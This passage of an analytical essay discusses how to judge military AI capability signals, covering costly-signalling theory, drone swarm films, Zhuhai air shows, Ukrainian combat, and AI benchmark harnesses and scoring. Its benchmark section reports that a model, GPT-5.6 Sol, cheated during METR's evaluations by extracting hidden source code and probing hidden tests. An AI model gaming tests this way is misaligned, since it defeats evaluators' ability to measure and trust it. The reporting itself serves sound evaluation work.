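A defence ministry could adapt the scheme to show capability. It could tie its hands by announcing the date and conditions of a public trial, so that cancelling would be embarrassing. It could also train a thousand swarm operators before buying most of the drones. This would be a reducible cost, since the training is useful only if the swarm works.

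A company's promise doesn't bind its government, but rivals may not distinguish between the company and the government. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's capabilities to American state power. DeepMind had built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human. CSET thinks governments and companies can make their commitments more credible by sending compatible messages.

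In some crises, intent matters more than capability. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites military scholars who argue that John F. Kennedy's main question during the Cuban Missile Crisis was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, rather than whether it had nuclear-capable missiles in Cuba. Automation could make intent harder to judge. If a drone enters a neighbouring state's airspace, that state may not know whether a commander ordered the flight or the software chose the route.

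The Americans sent reducible-cost signals in the same crisis. Kennedy evacuated the families of personnel at the Guantanamo base in Cuba, which was expensive and disruptive but would have saved lives in a war. Quek adds that Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Nikita Khrushchev received that report just before deciding to write his 26 October letter proposing a peaceful settlement. He had other alarming intelligence that day, including the high alert level of American forces, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report influenced him.

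### Whether costly signals work

In December 2017, Quek gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which Country X threatens to go to war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat. Raising sunk costs from 0 to 10 increased the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27. The same change increased the rating from 4.45 to 4.91 for tying hands and from 3.11 to 4.95 for reducible costs. For instalment costs, the rating rose from 4.00 to 4.35, an increase that could have been due to chance.

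Low costs raised the average rating only when they were reducible. For the other kinds, the average rating was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though these differences could also be due to chance. Quek suggests that a low-cost signal may reveal that the sender isn't willing to bear a higher cost.

The comparison between kinds of signal is less reliable than it looks. Ratings for the zero-cost versions of the scenario ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, which suggests that the wording affected the answers. At the highest cost, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same. The participants were also ordinary Americans judging a threat, not intelligence analysts judging a weapon. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon offer some reassurance about the use of ordinary participants in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. Their survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament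 found that sunk costs and tied hands affected how both leaders and the public judged resolve.

Governments don't seem to use all of these signals, however. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (Altman and Quek, 2024) reviews the examples of sunk costs in the mainstream literature and finds almost no clear-cut cases. It argues that states would rather spend the money on improving their chances in a war or on paying some of its costs in advance. An analyst looking at an expensive AI programme should therefore ask what the money buys. A state that builds a large jamming range probably wants to test its drones there, whatever effect the range has on its image.

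Real military moves usually combine several kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, models moves that both sink costs and tie hands, and finds that a rational state may still bluff with them, so a rival that sees an expensive mobilisation can't assume the sender is serious.

Researchers also disagree about why mobilisations work. One explanation is that a leader who visibly moves troops would lose face by backing down, and another is that the troops make it easier to win. Post and Sechser tested both in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, using new data on coercive threats. They found that mobilising during a crisis made *compellent threats*, which demand that a rival change what it is doing, more effective, probably because it changed the local balance of military power. They found much less support for the explanation based on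 losing face.

If the same is true of AI, stationing a swarm unit within range of a disputed island should add more credibility to a threat than broadcasting a film from a test range. But the unit changes the local balance only if the swarm works, and the rival may doubt that it does.

### Why capability needs demonstrating

Montgomery (2019) argues in *Signals of strength* that scholars have neglected this problem. They typically assume that states hide or play down their strength, advertise it for prestige, or use demonstrations to communicate their interests and resolve. But military strength can be hard to judge, so a state may have to demonstrate its strength before it can deter an enemy or reassure an ally. The argument seems especially strong for AI because outsiders can see so little of what a system can do.

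Demonstrating capability also tends to be safer than demonstrating intent. In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, the strategist Bernard Brodie noted early in the Cold War that showing capability is generally free of the political risks that often come with showing intent. A state can test a swarm far from any border without threatening anyone in particular. Flying it towards a neighbour shows more resolve but could start a fight.

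### What makes a demonstration stronger evidence

Letting outsiders set the conditions is one of the best ways to raise the likelihood ratio. Brodie writes that after the German arms maker Krupp began developing powerful steel guns in the 1870s, it invited artillery experts from all the principal nations to its testing ground at Meppen. The experts could see for themselves how the guns performed, though they would have learned more if they had also chosen the targets. The first Soviet atomic test was even harder to dismiss because the American president announced it, so other countries didn't have to take Moscow's word for it.

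Repeating a trial makes a display more convincing if the owner reports every attempt. Suppose a good swarm passes a certain trial 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. A good swarm is then three times as likely as a bad one to pass once (a likelihood ratio of 3), and 27 times as likely to pass three times in a row if the trials are independent. But if the team can fly ten times and release film of only one success, even a bad swarm has a 97% chance of producing that film, so the likelihood ratio falls to barely above 1. This matters for CCTV's swarm report because the accounts of it leave out how many attempts the team made.

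Published failures make the successes more believable. If the team promises beforehand to publish all ten results, and the swarm passes nine times and fails once, the likelihood ratio is about 2,800. The failure divides the ratio by seven, but if the team had reported only successes, the observer might wonder whether it had left out failures. An analyst shouldn't take 2,800 literally, because flights by the same team on the same range are not really independent. Even if the ratio were much smaller, the ten results would be better evidence than one film of a perfect flight.

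Governments once routinely published their failures. In the nineteenth century, the London weekly *Engineering* discussed design mistakes in new Royal Navy ships, and Brodie found that disclosure of this kind was close to universal. A foreign navy could trust the magazine's praise more because the magazine also printed criticism, but the foreign navy also learned about the ships' weak points.

In combat, the enemy sets the conditions and wants the system to fail. After the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, Montgomery warned in War on the Rocks that optimists about American credibility might underestimate how much past operations influence judgements about future ones. Such judgements can go wrong if the next enemy is very different. For example, a swarm that has flown over Gaza may not cope with the jammers of a large modern army.

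A rival may also ignore excellent evidence. The Prussian army had adopted the needle-gun, a fast-loading rifle, by 1851, and used it in 1864 while fighting alongside the Austrians against Denmark. According to Brodie, the Austrians had every opportunity to see its advantages and adopt it, but did not. Two years later the Prussians defeated them at Sadowa, and the rifle traditionally gets much of the credit.

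Evidence that a weapon works doesn't show how many of them a state has. Mahnken uses the mitrailleuse, a French machine gun, as an example of excessive secrecy. Brodie says that officers from several armies, including the Prussian, had inspected the gun in Brussels and knew its design well. He thinks the French were trying to hide that they were building it in large numbers and planned to rely on it. Copying AI software costs almost nothing, so an observer should count what the software needs, such as drones, launch vehicles, trained operators or chips. Purchase contracts and training schedules are better evidence of these than any single demonstration flight.

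### Showing that a system exists but not how it works

A convincing demonstration can reveal too much. Richard Pinch, a former adviser at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told Wilner and colleagues that revealing capabilities to bad actors would be "educating the adversary" about what to watch for. Wilner and colleagues would like an AI equivalent of an open nuclear or anti-satellite test, one that hides the technology as Anthony Finkelstein advises, but they leave its design to future research.

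Such a test seems possible for some uses of AI. A rival could write a large computer program, hide twenty flaws in it and give the other side's model an hour to find them. It could then check the answers against its own list without seeing the model. Human experts might help the model cheat, but a short deadline and many different programs would make that harder. The test would reveal no real vulnerabilities, since the flaws exist only in the test program. The rival would learn what kinds of flaws the model tends to miss, but not whether any military unit uses the model.

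Finkelstein's approach is much harder to apply to surveillance. When the European Union used AI to help intercept people smugglers in the Mediterranean, the smugglers began sending misleading mobile phone data. They probably didn't need to know how the system worked, only what sort of data it used. To prove that such a system works, a border agency would have to say which boats it had found and when. Smugglers could then compare those boats with the ones that got through and work out how the agency had found them.

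A drone swarm falls between these cases. If foreign observers choose the jamming, they may find out which kinds defeat the swarm. The owner could limit this by having them choose from its own list. But a bad swarm would then be more likely to pass, because the owner could leave out the jamming that the swarm handles worst. If the chance of a bad swarm passing rises from 5% to 20%, the likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 3, and the analyst who started at 30% would end at about 56% instead of 84%. The owner can judge whether the extra secrecy is worth this loss with the same calculation it uses to decide whether to reveal the swarm at all.

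The owner also has to think about who will understand the evidence. Lewis (1989), in *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a study for the US Air Force, agrees that a state needn't reveal every attribute of a secret weapon, but says a revelation can stop a crisis only if the rival's top leaders understand it and find it credible. Technical revelations ordinarily impress only low-level experts, and their importance can get distorted or diluted on the way up. A radio engineer may find the jamming trial far more convincing than the film, while a head of government may remember only the 200 drones on television. The owner could show leaders something simple and give their experts the data to check it.

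Lewis also warns against getting a reputation as an "inveterate schemer". Once a rival has caught a state faking one display, it will assume the state is more likely to fake others, which lowers the likelihood ratio of every later display, including honest ones.

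## Judging parades, air shows and filmed military trials

Analysts usually have a few minutes of state television, or photographs of a new drone on a parade truck. They rarely get to choose the jamming used in a rival's trial or read the results of every flight. They can still learn something by asking the same seven questions about each display.

1. Did the system move, or did it only stand on a truck? A stationary drone may have no working engine or software.
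2. Who chose the conditions? An owner can pick a calm day, an empty range and a target that stands out.
3. Did the team know the task in advance? If so, it could load the routes and target positions before take-off.
4. What did humans do? They may have steered, picked the targets, approved the attack or only started the run.
5. How many attempts did the team make, and how many failed?
6. How many units exist, and who operates them?
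7. What happened under jamming?

A photograph can sometimes answer the first question, but answering the last usually requires the owner's records, a radio receiver near the test range, or evidence from a war.

The opponent in a filmed military trial is often only partly independent. Morris and colleagues describe Chinese television footage of 4 January 2026 in which a naval unit defended itself against waves of drones sent by a "blue force", a team that plays the enemy. This is a harder test than a demonstration staged only for the camera, because the blue force has some reason to want the defenders to fail. But both teams answer to the same navy, which can tell the blue force how to attack.

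### What a few successes can prove

Suppose a drone hits its target 20% of the time. The chance that it misses ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so its owner has an 89% chance of filming at least one hit in ten attempts. For any success rate *p* and number of attempts *n*, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Editing can make a film even less informative. Suppose a mission has three stages, launch, search and strike, and each works 20% of the time, independently of the others. A team that flies ten full missions has about an 8% chance of at least one complete success. If it instead tries each stage ten times, it has about a 71% chance of getting a good clip of every stage, and an editor can join the clips into a mission that never happened. Uncut footage of a whole flight is therefore much better evidence than a heavily edited film.

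Even an honest series of successes proves less than people tend to think. Five successes in five trials support only a true success rate above about 55%, at 95% confidence. The reason is that a system with a 55% success rate would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. The same reasoning gives these limits for longer perfect records:

| Successes in a row | Supports a true rate above |
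|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

Nine successes in ten trials support a success rate above about 61%, so a team that admits to one failure can have a stronger case than a team with five successes and no failures. This comparison assumes that each team fixed its number of trials in advance and reported all of them.

Trials of a drone swarm are easy to miscount. A single flight of 200 drones is closer to one trial than to 200, because the drones share the same software and the same weather. A fault in the code could bring down all of them.

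### Zhuhai in 2016 and the Uran-9 in Syria

At the 2016 air show in Zhuhai, in southern China, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison. A separate animated film showed the drones destroying a missile launcher, according to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. The flight was evidence that the supplier could fly 67 drones together, but the strike was only animated, so it was a claim about what the drones might do one day. A visitor who saw both could easily remember them as one event.

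Russia's Uran-9, an unmanned armoured vehicle with a cannon and anti-tank missiles, shows how little a parade can reveal about performance in the field. In May 2018 trucks carried it across Red Square. The Russian military had tried it in Syria, and The Indian Express, which doesn't name the vehicle, reports that it failed there, "losing its signal and missing targets".

At a conference that June, a research institute of the Russian defence ministry reported that operators had lost control of the vehicle for up to a minute on 17 occasions, and for up to an hour and a half on two. Among low buildings they could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away, although the designers had promised several kilometres. It also couldn't fire accurately on the move. These admissions are unusually believable because they came from the owner's side and embarrassed it. The manufacturer's later statement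 that it had fixed the faults is much weaker evidence.

The Uran-9 depended heavily on remote control, so the trial revealed little about Russian AI. It did resolve the fourth question, about what humans do, by showing that a vehicle that looked like a robot tank needed an operator a few streets away.

### The Chinese swarm films

CCTV's January 2026 report mainly added the claim that one soldier could control 200 drones. The broadcaster had already used the figure of 200 in 2024, when it released footage of Swarm 1, a truck that can launch up to 48 fixed-wing drones, and said that several trucks could launch swarms of up to 200, according to Hindustan Times' *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, which relays The Wall Street Journal. An analyst who took the 2026 report as evidence of a sudden jump in numbers would have misread it.

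That claim is hard to reconcile with other Chinese figures. Four trucks carry 192 drones, so a swarm of more than 200 needs at least five. SlashGear reports that the command vehicle CETC sells with its newer Swarm-2 launcher controls up to 96 drones, or two truckloads. With that equipment, more than 200 drones would need at least three command vehicles. The National University of Defence Technology may have used a different control station, or it may have counted only the person who gives the overall order and not the vehicle crews, but the reports don't include enough detail to tell.

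China Times' *戰場無人化時代來臨 珠海航展蜂群無人機關切度暴增* describes a video about the Swarm-2 from the 2024 Zhuhai show, in which the operator draws a search area with a mouse, then chooses the number of drones, their formation and the type of task. The drones line up and plan their own search routes. If the video is accurate, one person could plausibly run a large search, because the work hardly grows with the number of drones. Attacks are harder, because a person who has to approve each target may become the bottleneck long before the swarm reaches 200 drones.

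According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, CCTV reported that the university's tests took place under deliberate electromagnetic interference. This is more evidence about jamming than most displays offer, but a swarm uses at least three kinds of radio signal. One connects the operator to the drones, another connects the drones to each other, and a third comes from navigation satellites. A swarm that can work without the first may still fail without the second or third.

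Chinese engineers' accounts of how their drones coordinate are hard to reconcile. Xiang Xiaojia, the university researcher who explained the 200-drone test, said that the drones divide tasks by "autonomous negotiation", according to Ekonomim. CETC's engineers say that their drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal", in a film described by the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Drones that negotiate have to exchange signals. Without radio, they would have to watch each other with cameras, use light, or follow a plan agreed earlier. "Zero signal" may mean only that the drones have lost their link to the operator. The two teams were also describing different projects, so an analyst shouldn't attribute both abilities to a single swarm.

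Press reports in January also mentioned a fight in which five defending drones destroyed five attackers in 5.3 seconds. Ekonomim describes it as a simulation at Beihang University in Beijing. The engineers had trained the defenders to pick out the most vulnerable enemy, as hawks do, and the attackers to dodge like doves. Hindustan Times reports that the research earned them a patent in April 2024, almost two years before articles mentioned it alongside the 200-drone film.

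The same engineers built both sides, so they decided how hard the doves were to beat. The time of 5.3 seconds is also less impressive than it sounds. Al Bayan reports that the Swarm-2's drones have a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour, at which a drone covers less than 150 metres in that time. Either the simulated drones were much faster than that or the fight began at very close range. In a real attack, finding the other side's drones would probably take far longer than shooting them down.

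### Choreographed flight and autonomous coordination

On 1 November 2026 the Chinese Air Force opened its anniversary celebrations with a light show of 2,000 drones over Zhuhai. The show had 15 themed displays, according to China Daily's *Chinese Air Force anniversary celebrations kick off with 2,000-drone show* (2026). In *空軍成立77周年｜珠海2000架無人機匯演 夜空拼出殲-20、殲-35A*, 盛 (2026) describes the drones forming a red star, the number 77 and eight J-20 stealth fighters with particles streaming from their engines.

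This show was ten times the size of the swarm in CCTV's report. But as China Times explains, drones in such shows fly a preset programme and exchange no information about their tasks. A designer has worked out where each light should be at every second. If a drone fails, it leaves a dark spot in the picture, whereas the other drones in an autonomous swarm would detect the loss and divide up the missing drone's work.

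Observers can look for signs of coordination in how the drones respond to changes after take-off. A team that wanted to prove coordination could let a visitor remove ten drones at random during the flight, or move the target. Analysts who have only radar tracks can compare several flights of the same mission. If the drones fly almost identical paths each time, even when the targets have moved, they are probably following preloaded routes. If the paths change sensibly with the targets, either the drones are coordinating or someone on the ground is sending them new instructions. A radio receiver could help distinguish between the two.

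Báo Mới's *Triển lãm Chu Hải 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about formation flying at air shows. A drone that cooperates with others in a programmed scenario may still be unable to organise itself in combat when it loses communications. But 200 drones with preloaded routes could attack an airfield or a radar station without communicating with one another, because the target doesn't move. How many drones and trucks the rival owns may therefore matter more to a planner defending fixed bases than whether the swarm is truly autonomous.

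### American dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, made by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights.

By the calculation above, this result supports a win rate above about 55% against that pilot under those rules. Even that is generous, because the five fights weren't independent. The pilot changed his tactics between fights and lasted longer in the final one. The rules also helped the program a great deal. It received its opponent's exact position, which a pilot has to work out from sensors and eyesight. The fight used only guns, and the program was good at head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid in human training. An accurate headline would have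 been that an AI with perfect information could beat a good pilot in a restricted form of simulated dogfight. That was still an achievement, and DARPA, not the winning company, had set the conditions.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly, moved the experiment into the air. In April 2024 DARPA and the Air Force announced that AI programs had flown it against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, during a series of 21 test flights. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but didn't have to take over during the dogfights. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in it while software was flying it.

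These flights gave far better evidence on the first question than a simulator could, and putting the secretary on board was a fairly risky way to show confidence in the software's safety. But DARPA and the Air Force didn't say who had won the dogfights. An analyst in Beijing would have learned that American software could manoeuvre safely near another fighter, but almost nothing about whether it could beat one. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, so the earlier flights tested different software and the series can't be counted as 21 trials of one system.

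By 2025 other countries were running such tests too. In May and June 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI program fly a Gripen E fighter in three tests. In the third, it flew a long-range practice fight against another real Gripen. A pilot was on board, and the program signalled to him when to fire.

A few months later an Australian-built Boeing drone, the MQ-28, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile. Boeing disclosed that a crewed fighter found and tracked the target, and that an operator on a crewed radar plane authorised the shot. The test is good evidence that an unmanned aircraft can carry a missile to the right place and fire it on command, but it doesn't show that the drone could have found the target alone or would cope with an enemy that shoots back.

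The American company Anduril first flew Fury, a combat drone designed to fly alongside fighter jets, in October 2025. It began manufacturing the drone at a factory in Ohio in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, The Indian Express reports. A foreign analyst should next look for aircraft leaving the factory and pilots training with them.

### Prototypes and squadrons

Chinese combat drones have often appeared in public well before they were ready. A large mothership drone designed to release smaller ones was due to go on show at Zhuhai in November 2024, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. The drone, now known as the Jiutian, did not make its first flight until December 2025. Visitors would have been wrong to assume that it could already fly, but also wrong to dismiss it as a mock-up of a drone that would never fly.

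The FH-97A, a combat drone meant to accompany fighters, took even longer. It appeared as a scale model in 2022. In 2024 several analysts expected China to need at least five more years to field it at scale, according to NextGen Defense's *China's Feihong FH-97A displayed at the Zhuhai air show 2024*. The one at the 2026 show was apparently full-sized, and pictures had emerged of the drone taking off from a runway. UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* (2026), which relays the American site The War Zone, says the drone carried Air Force insignia but that these don't prove it has entered service.

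Parades are somewhat better evidence than air shows that a weapon has been fielded, because companies also use air shows to exhibit products they hope to sell. Before the Beijing parade of September 2025, The Aviationist (2025) argued that the PLA would almost certainly buy a new combat drone spotted on a truck, because China traditionally shows new military systems in its parades. But a country's habits can change. When the J-20 fighter appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2016, Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute told Fortune (2016) that publicly showing weapons "that aren't in full squadron service yet" was a change of tactics for the Chinese.

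Serial numbers can also indicate whether a military unit is using the aircraft on display. The defence publisher Janes noticed that four aircraft in the 2025 parade had numbers similar to those of a drone brigade at Hotan airbase in Xinjiang. That suggests a military unit was operating them, or was about to. But analysts regard Hotan as a test site for new aircraft, so the brigade may be evaluating the drones rather than preparing to fight with them.

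The two-seat J-20S flew over the same parade. AI is meant to help the pilot in its rear seat process information and control several drones. In a commentary, Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies took this as a sign that controlling drones from crewed aircraft was "becoming a reality", but the flypast showed only that the aircraft flies. Training is more informative. By November 2026 China was training its fighter pilots with unmanned wingmen, according to International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026). The air force evidently expects its pilots to need this skill, and may be preparing before the drones arrive. Because the wingmen are simulated, the training can't show how many real ones exist.

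### Zhuhai in December 2026

The sixteenth Zhuhai air show, which opened on 7 December 2026, had more unmanned equipment than one analyst could follow, but the aircraft in the main flying programme were crewed. Global Times' *16th Airshow China holds full-scale rehearsal with J-20A, J-35A in spotlight* (2026) named only crewed aircraft, fighters and a transport plane, as completing flights at the full rehearsal on 4 December. The Air Force's flying line-up, announced in Global Times' *Bayi Aerobatic Team arrives in Zhuhai, to perform alongside Russian, UAE teams* (2026), also consisted of crewed types. The Navy planned to fly six crewed types while its new WZ-2 unmanned helicopter stood in the outdoor display, according to Global Times' *PLA Navy to debut JL-15 trainer aircraft, WZ-2 unmanned helicopter* (2026).

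The organisers put many of the drones in a separate zone at Lianzhou, where 90 companies registered 40 aircraft. Several new models were registered to fly there, and companies planned to demonstrate ways of stopping drones, according to ITHome's *我国一批自研重器将集中亮相 2026 珠海航展* (2026). The Zhuhai programme therefore included drone flights, but the most advanced drones were mainly there for display.

| System | Plan for the show | What that leaves open |
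|---|---|---|
| WZ-2 unmanned helicopter | Stands outdoors | How well it flies |
| CH-7 and CH-9 combat drones | Full-size aircraft on view | How much they do without an operator |
| FH-97A combat drone | Full-size aircraft on view, with flight-test pictures from elsewhere | Whether it has finished testing |
| Hongshan swarm-control system | Sends orders to a distant base and completes an operation in simulation | Whether its links survive jamming |
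| Robot wolves and humanoid soldier | Move in ground displays from 11 to 13 December | How much people steer them |
| New drones at Lianzhou | Some fly | Who chose the routes and tasks |

The CH-7 first appeared at Zhuhai in 2018, according to CNA's *China showcases its latest military hardware, and ambitions, at Zhuhai*. Zhao (2026) reports in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* that its manufacturer promised "full-scale operational units" of both the CH-7 and the CH-9 for the 2026 show. The manufacturer's term "operational" could mean that the air force uses the drone, or only that the unit on display can fly.

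The Hongshan display combined a real test with a simulated one. Its developer planned to send commands by satellite and drone data links from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away. The system would then take a group of unmanned vehicles through a whole operation in what Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (2026) calls "closed-loop simulation". If the developer carries out the plan, the communications are real, but they cross friendly territory in peacetime, and in a war an enemy would attack the satellite links. The programmers also choose how difficult the simulated battle is.

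The fourth question matters most for the robots. The humanoid soldier was due to crawl, scout and take part in bomb disposal alongside the robot wolves, according to United Daily News' *能匍匐會排爆！大陸人形機器兵首亮相* (2026). In an earlier urban combat exercise, operators had directed robot wolves with voice commands and data gloves. According to a social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *China își prezintă noile tehnologii militare* (2026), someone in a special suit can also control the humanoid, which copies the wearer's movements almost exactly. A spectator who watches it crawl under an obstacle can't tell whether software or a person off stage is controlling it.

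The absence of an impressive AI flight at an air show is only weak evidence that the host lacks the capability. Gao Xiang, an Air Force official, said the flying displays would present what the service can currently make public, according to Global Times' *16th Airshow China to showcase Navy equipment on large scale*. Air shows also have strict safety requirements, which make a new autonomous drone a poor choice to fly near a crowd, even if it would perform well in combat.

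The larger uncertainty is whether all this equipment works together. Collin Koh, a security scholar in Singapore, told Reuters that "integration is the unknown" (*China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show*, Daily Maverick, 2026). The show included mock helicopter assaults and counter-drone attacks, but the participants had rehearsed them.

### What combat in Ukraine has revealed

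Observers can answer many of the seven questions by looking at combat, because nobody knows the full task beforehand and the jamming is real. Both armies in Ukraine have also used drones often enough to make estimates of their success rates informative.

Those rates were lower than arms fairs suggest. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that small attack drones under manual control hit their targets about 10% to 20% of the time, and that software that steers the last part of the flight could raise this to about 70% or 80%. Her figures are rough and depend partly on people who build or use the drones. Even so, they make the first calculation above quite realistic. At a 15% hit rate, a manufacturer that flies ten drones has about an 80% chance of filming at least one hit.

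The useful AI was also less spectacular than a swarm. When jamming cuts the video link near the ground, it keeps the drone pointed at a target a person has already chosen. Russia's Lancet drone went through a similar change. Humans piloted it at first, and its makers later added autonomous targeting, The Indian Express reports. At an air show, a drone that stays on course for the last few hundred metres would look much like any other.

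Ukrainian swarms have been small. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a unit that had used swarm software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, one to scout and two to carry bombs. The company had tested the software with up to 25. These missions are better evidence of a deployed capability than one film of 200 drones, although they don't show whether the software would work with that many.

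In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks and launched them at Russian bomber bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said about as many operators flew them, so the attack didn't need a swarm. It depended on surprise, on getting the trucks into position and on having more than a hundred trained people available. Having one soldier control 200 drones would have saved labour, but labour wasn't the main difficulty.

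Combat also showed that there are cheap alternatives to AI. Both sides began flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's signals and can't be jammed by radio. These drones have limited range and the cable can snag, but they solve much of the jamming problem that CCTV presented as a reason for autonomous swarms. An analyst who had watched only the swarm films would not have thought to look for this alternative.

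Evidence from combat is also biased, because armies publish the strikes that succeed. A hundred videos of burning tanks may come from a thousand attempts, and the 89% calculation applies to them too. Combat results can also become outdated within months when the enemy changes its jammers.

China has studied the Ukraine war more systematically than any other outside power, but there are limits to what it can learn from a war it isn't fighting, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026). Chinese forces haven't fought a war since the late 1970s, so foreign analysts have no recent combat record to compare with the films. Their estimates of how the PLA's drone swarms would perform under heavy jamming should therefore have a very wide range. They could narrow it somewhat by recording radio signals during Chinese exercises, especially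 ones in which the blue force, playing the enemy, wins.

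## Judging benchmark scores and laboratory announcements

Companies mostly show what their general AI models can do by announcing them and publishing their scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks. A benchmark score, like a film of drones, comes from a demonstration under chosen conditions, though it looks more objective because it is a number and competing models are given the same test. The tester decides which version of the model to use, what harness to put around it, how much money it may spend and what counts as a success. Changing only one of these can turn a moderate score into a nearly perfect one.

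### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out by experiment what the goal is and how to reach it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published results for the model with two different harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

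With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for long tasks. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
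| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness. It probably failed many games with the Standard harness because it lost track of what it had worked out, not because the games were too hard.

Both scores are legitimate. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra plays with its developer's own tools. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, so an analyst comparing American and Chinese models should use the 62.7% score.

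The most widely shared comparison mixed results from two harnesses. The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that the site's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. With the same harness, Astra gained 55 percentage points over Sol, not 92. That is still a large improvement, and ARC Prize considers it a step change. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra can learn any skill as efficiently as a human, and notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

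### The scoring rule

In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR had trouble because Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same test harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

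The result depends on how METR treats those attempts:

- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is about 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure is best for comparing Sol with other models, because METR scored them by the same rule. It puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Other benchmark results and the general trend also led METR to believe that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

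A rival's cyber command might reasonably be interested in the cheating itself. A model that steals the answers has shown some skill at finding weaknesses in a computer system, even though it hasn't shown that it can write the software. An analyst who counts every such attempt as a failure could miss that skill. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model.

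METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

### The budget and the number of attempts

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which are still unsolved. In August 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 that he considered important and difficult, and Epoch AI made them into a benchmark. A model must write a proof or disproof that a computer program can check. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

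Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different harnesses, which brought its total to 5. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted in the benchmark, and the most expensive cost $1,384. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 it spent on the benchmark run.

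Epoch AI says the five solutions are not a benchmark score. A company's marketing department might have announced them without mentioning the other 63 problems. But the lower number can also mislead, because a government that badly wants one particular result won't stop at $300. What the model can do with a very large budget may be more relevant to a rival.

A new model may also get publicity for solving a difficult problem that older models could have solved if someone had tried them on it. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics. Zvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that existing models could solve at least some of them once people tried. A rival that took all ten as evidence of a new capability would have overestimated Astra's lead and underestimated the models already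 on sale.

### Faulty tests

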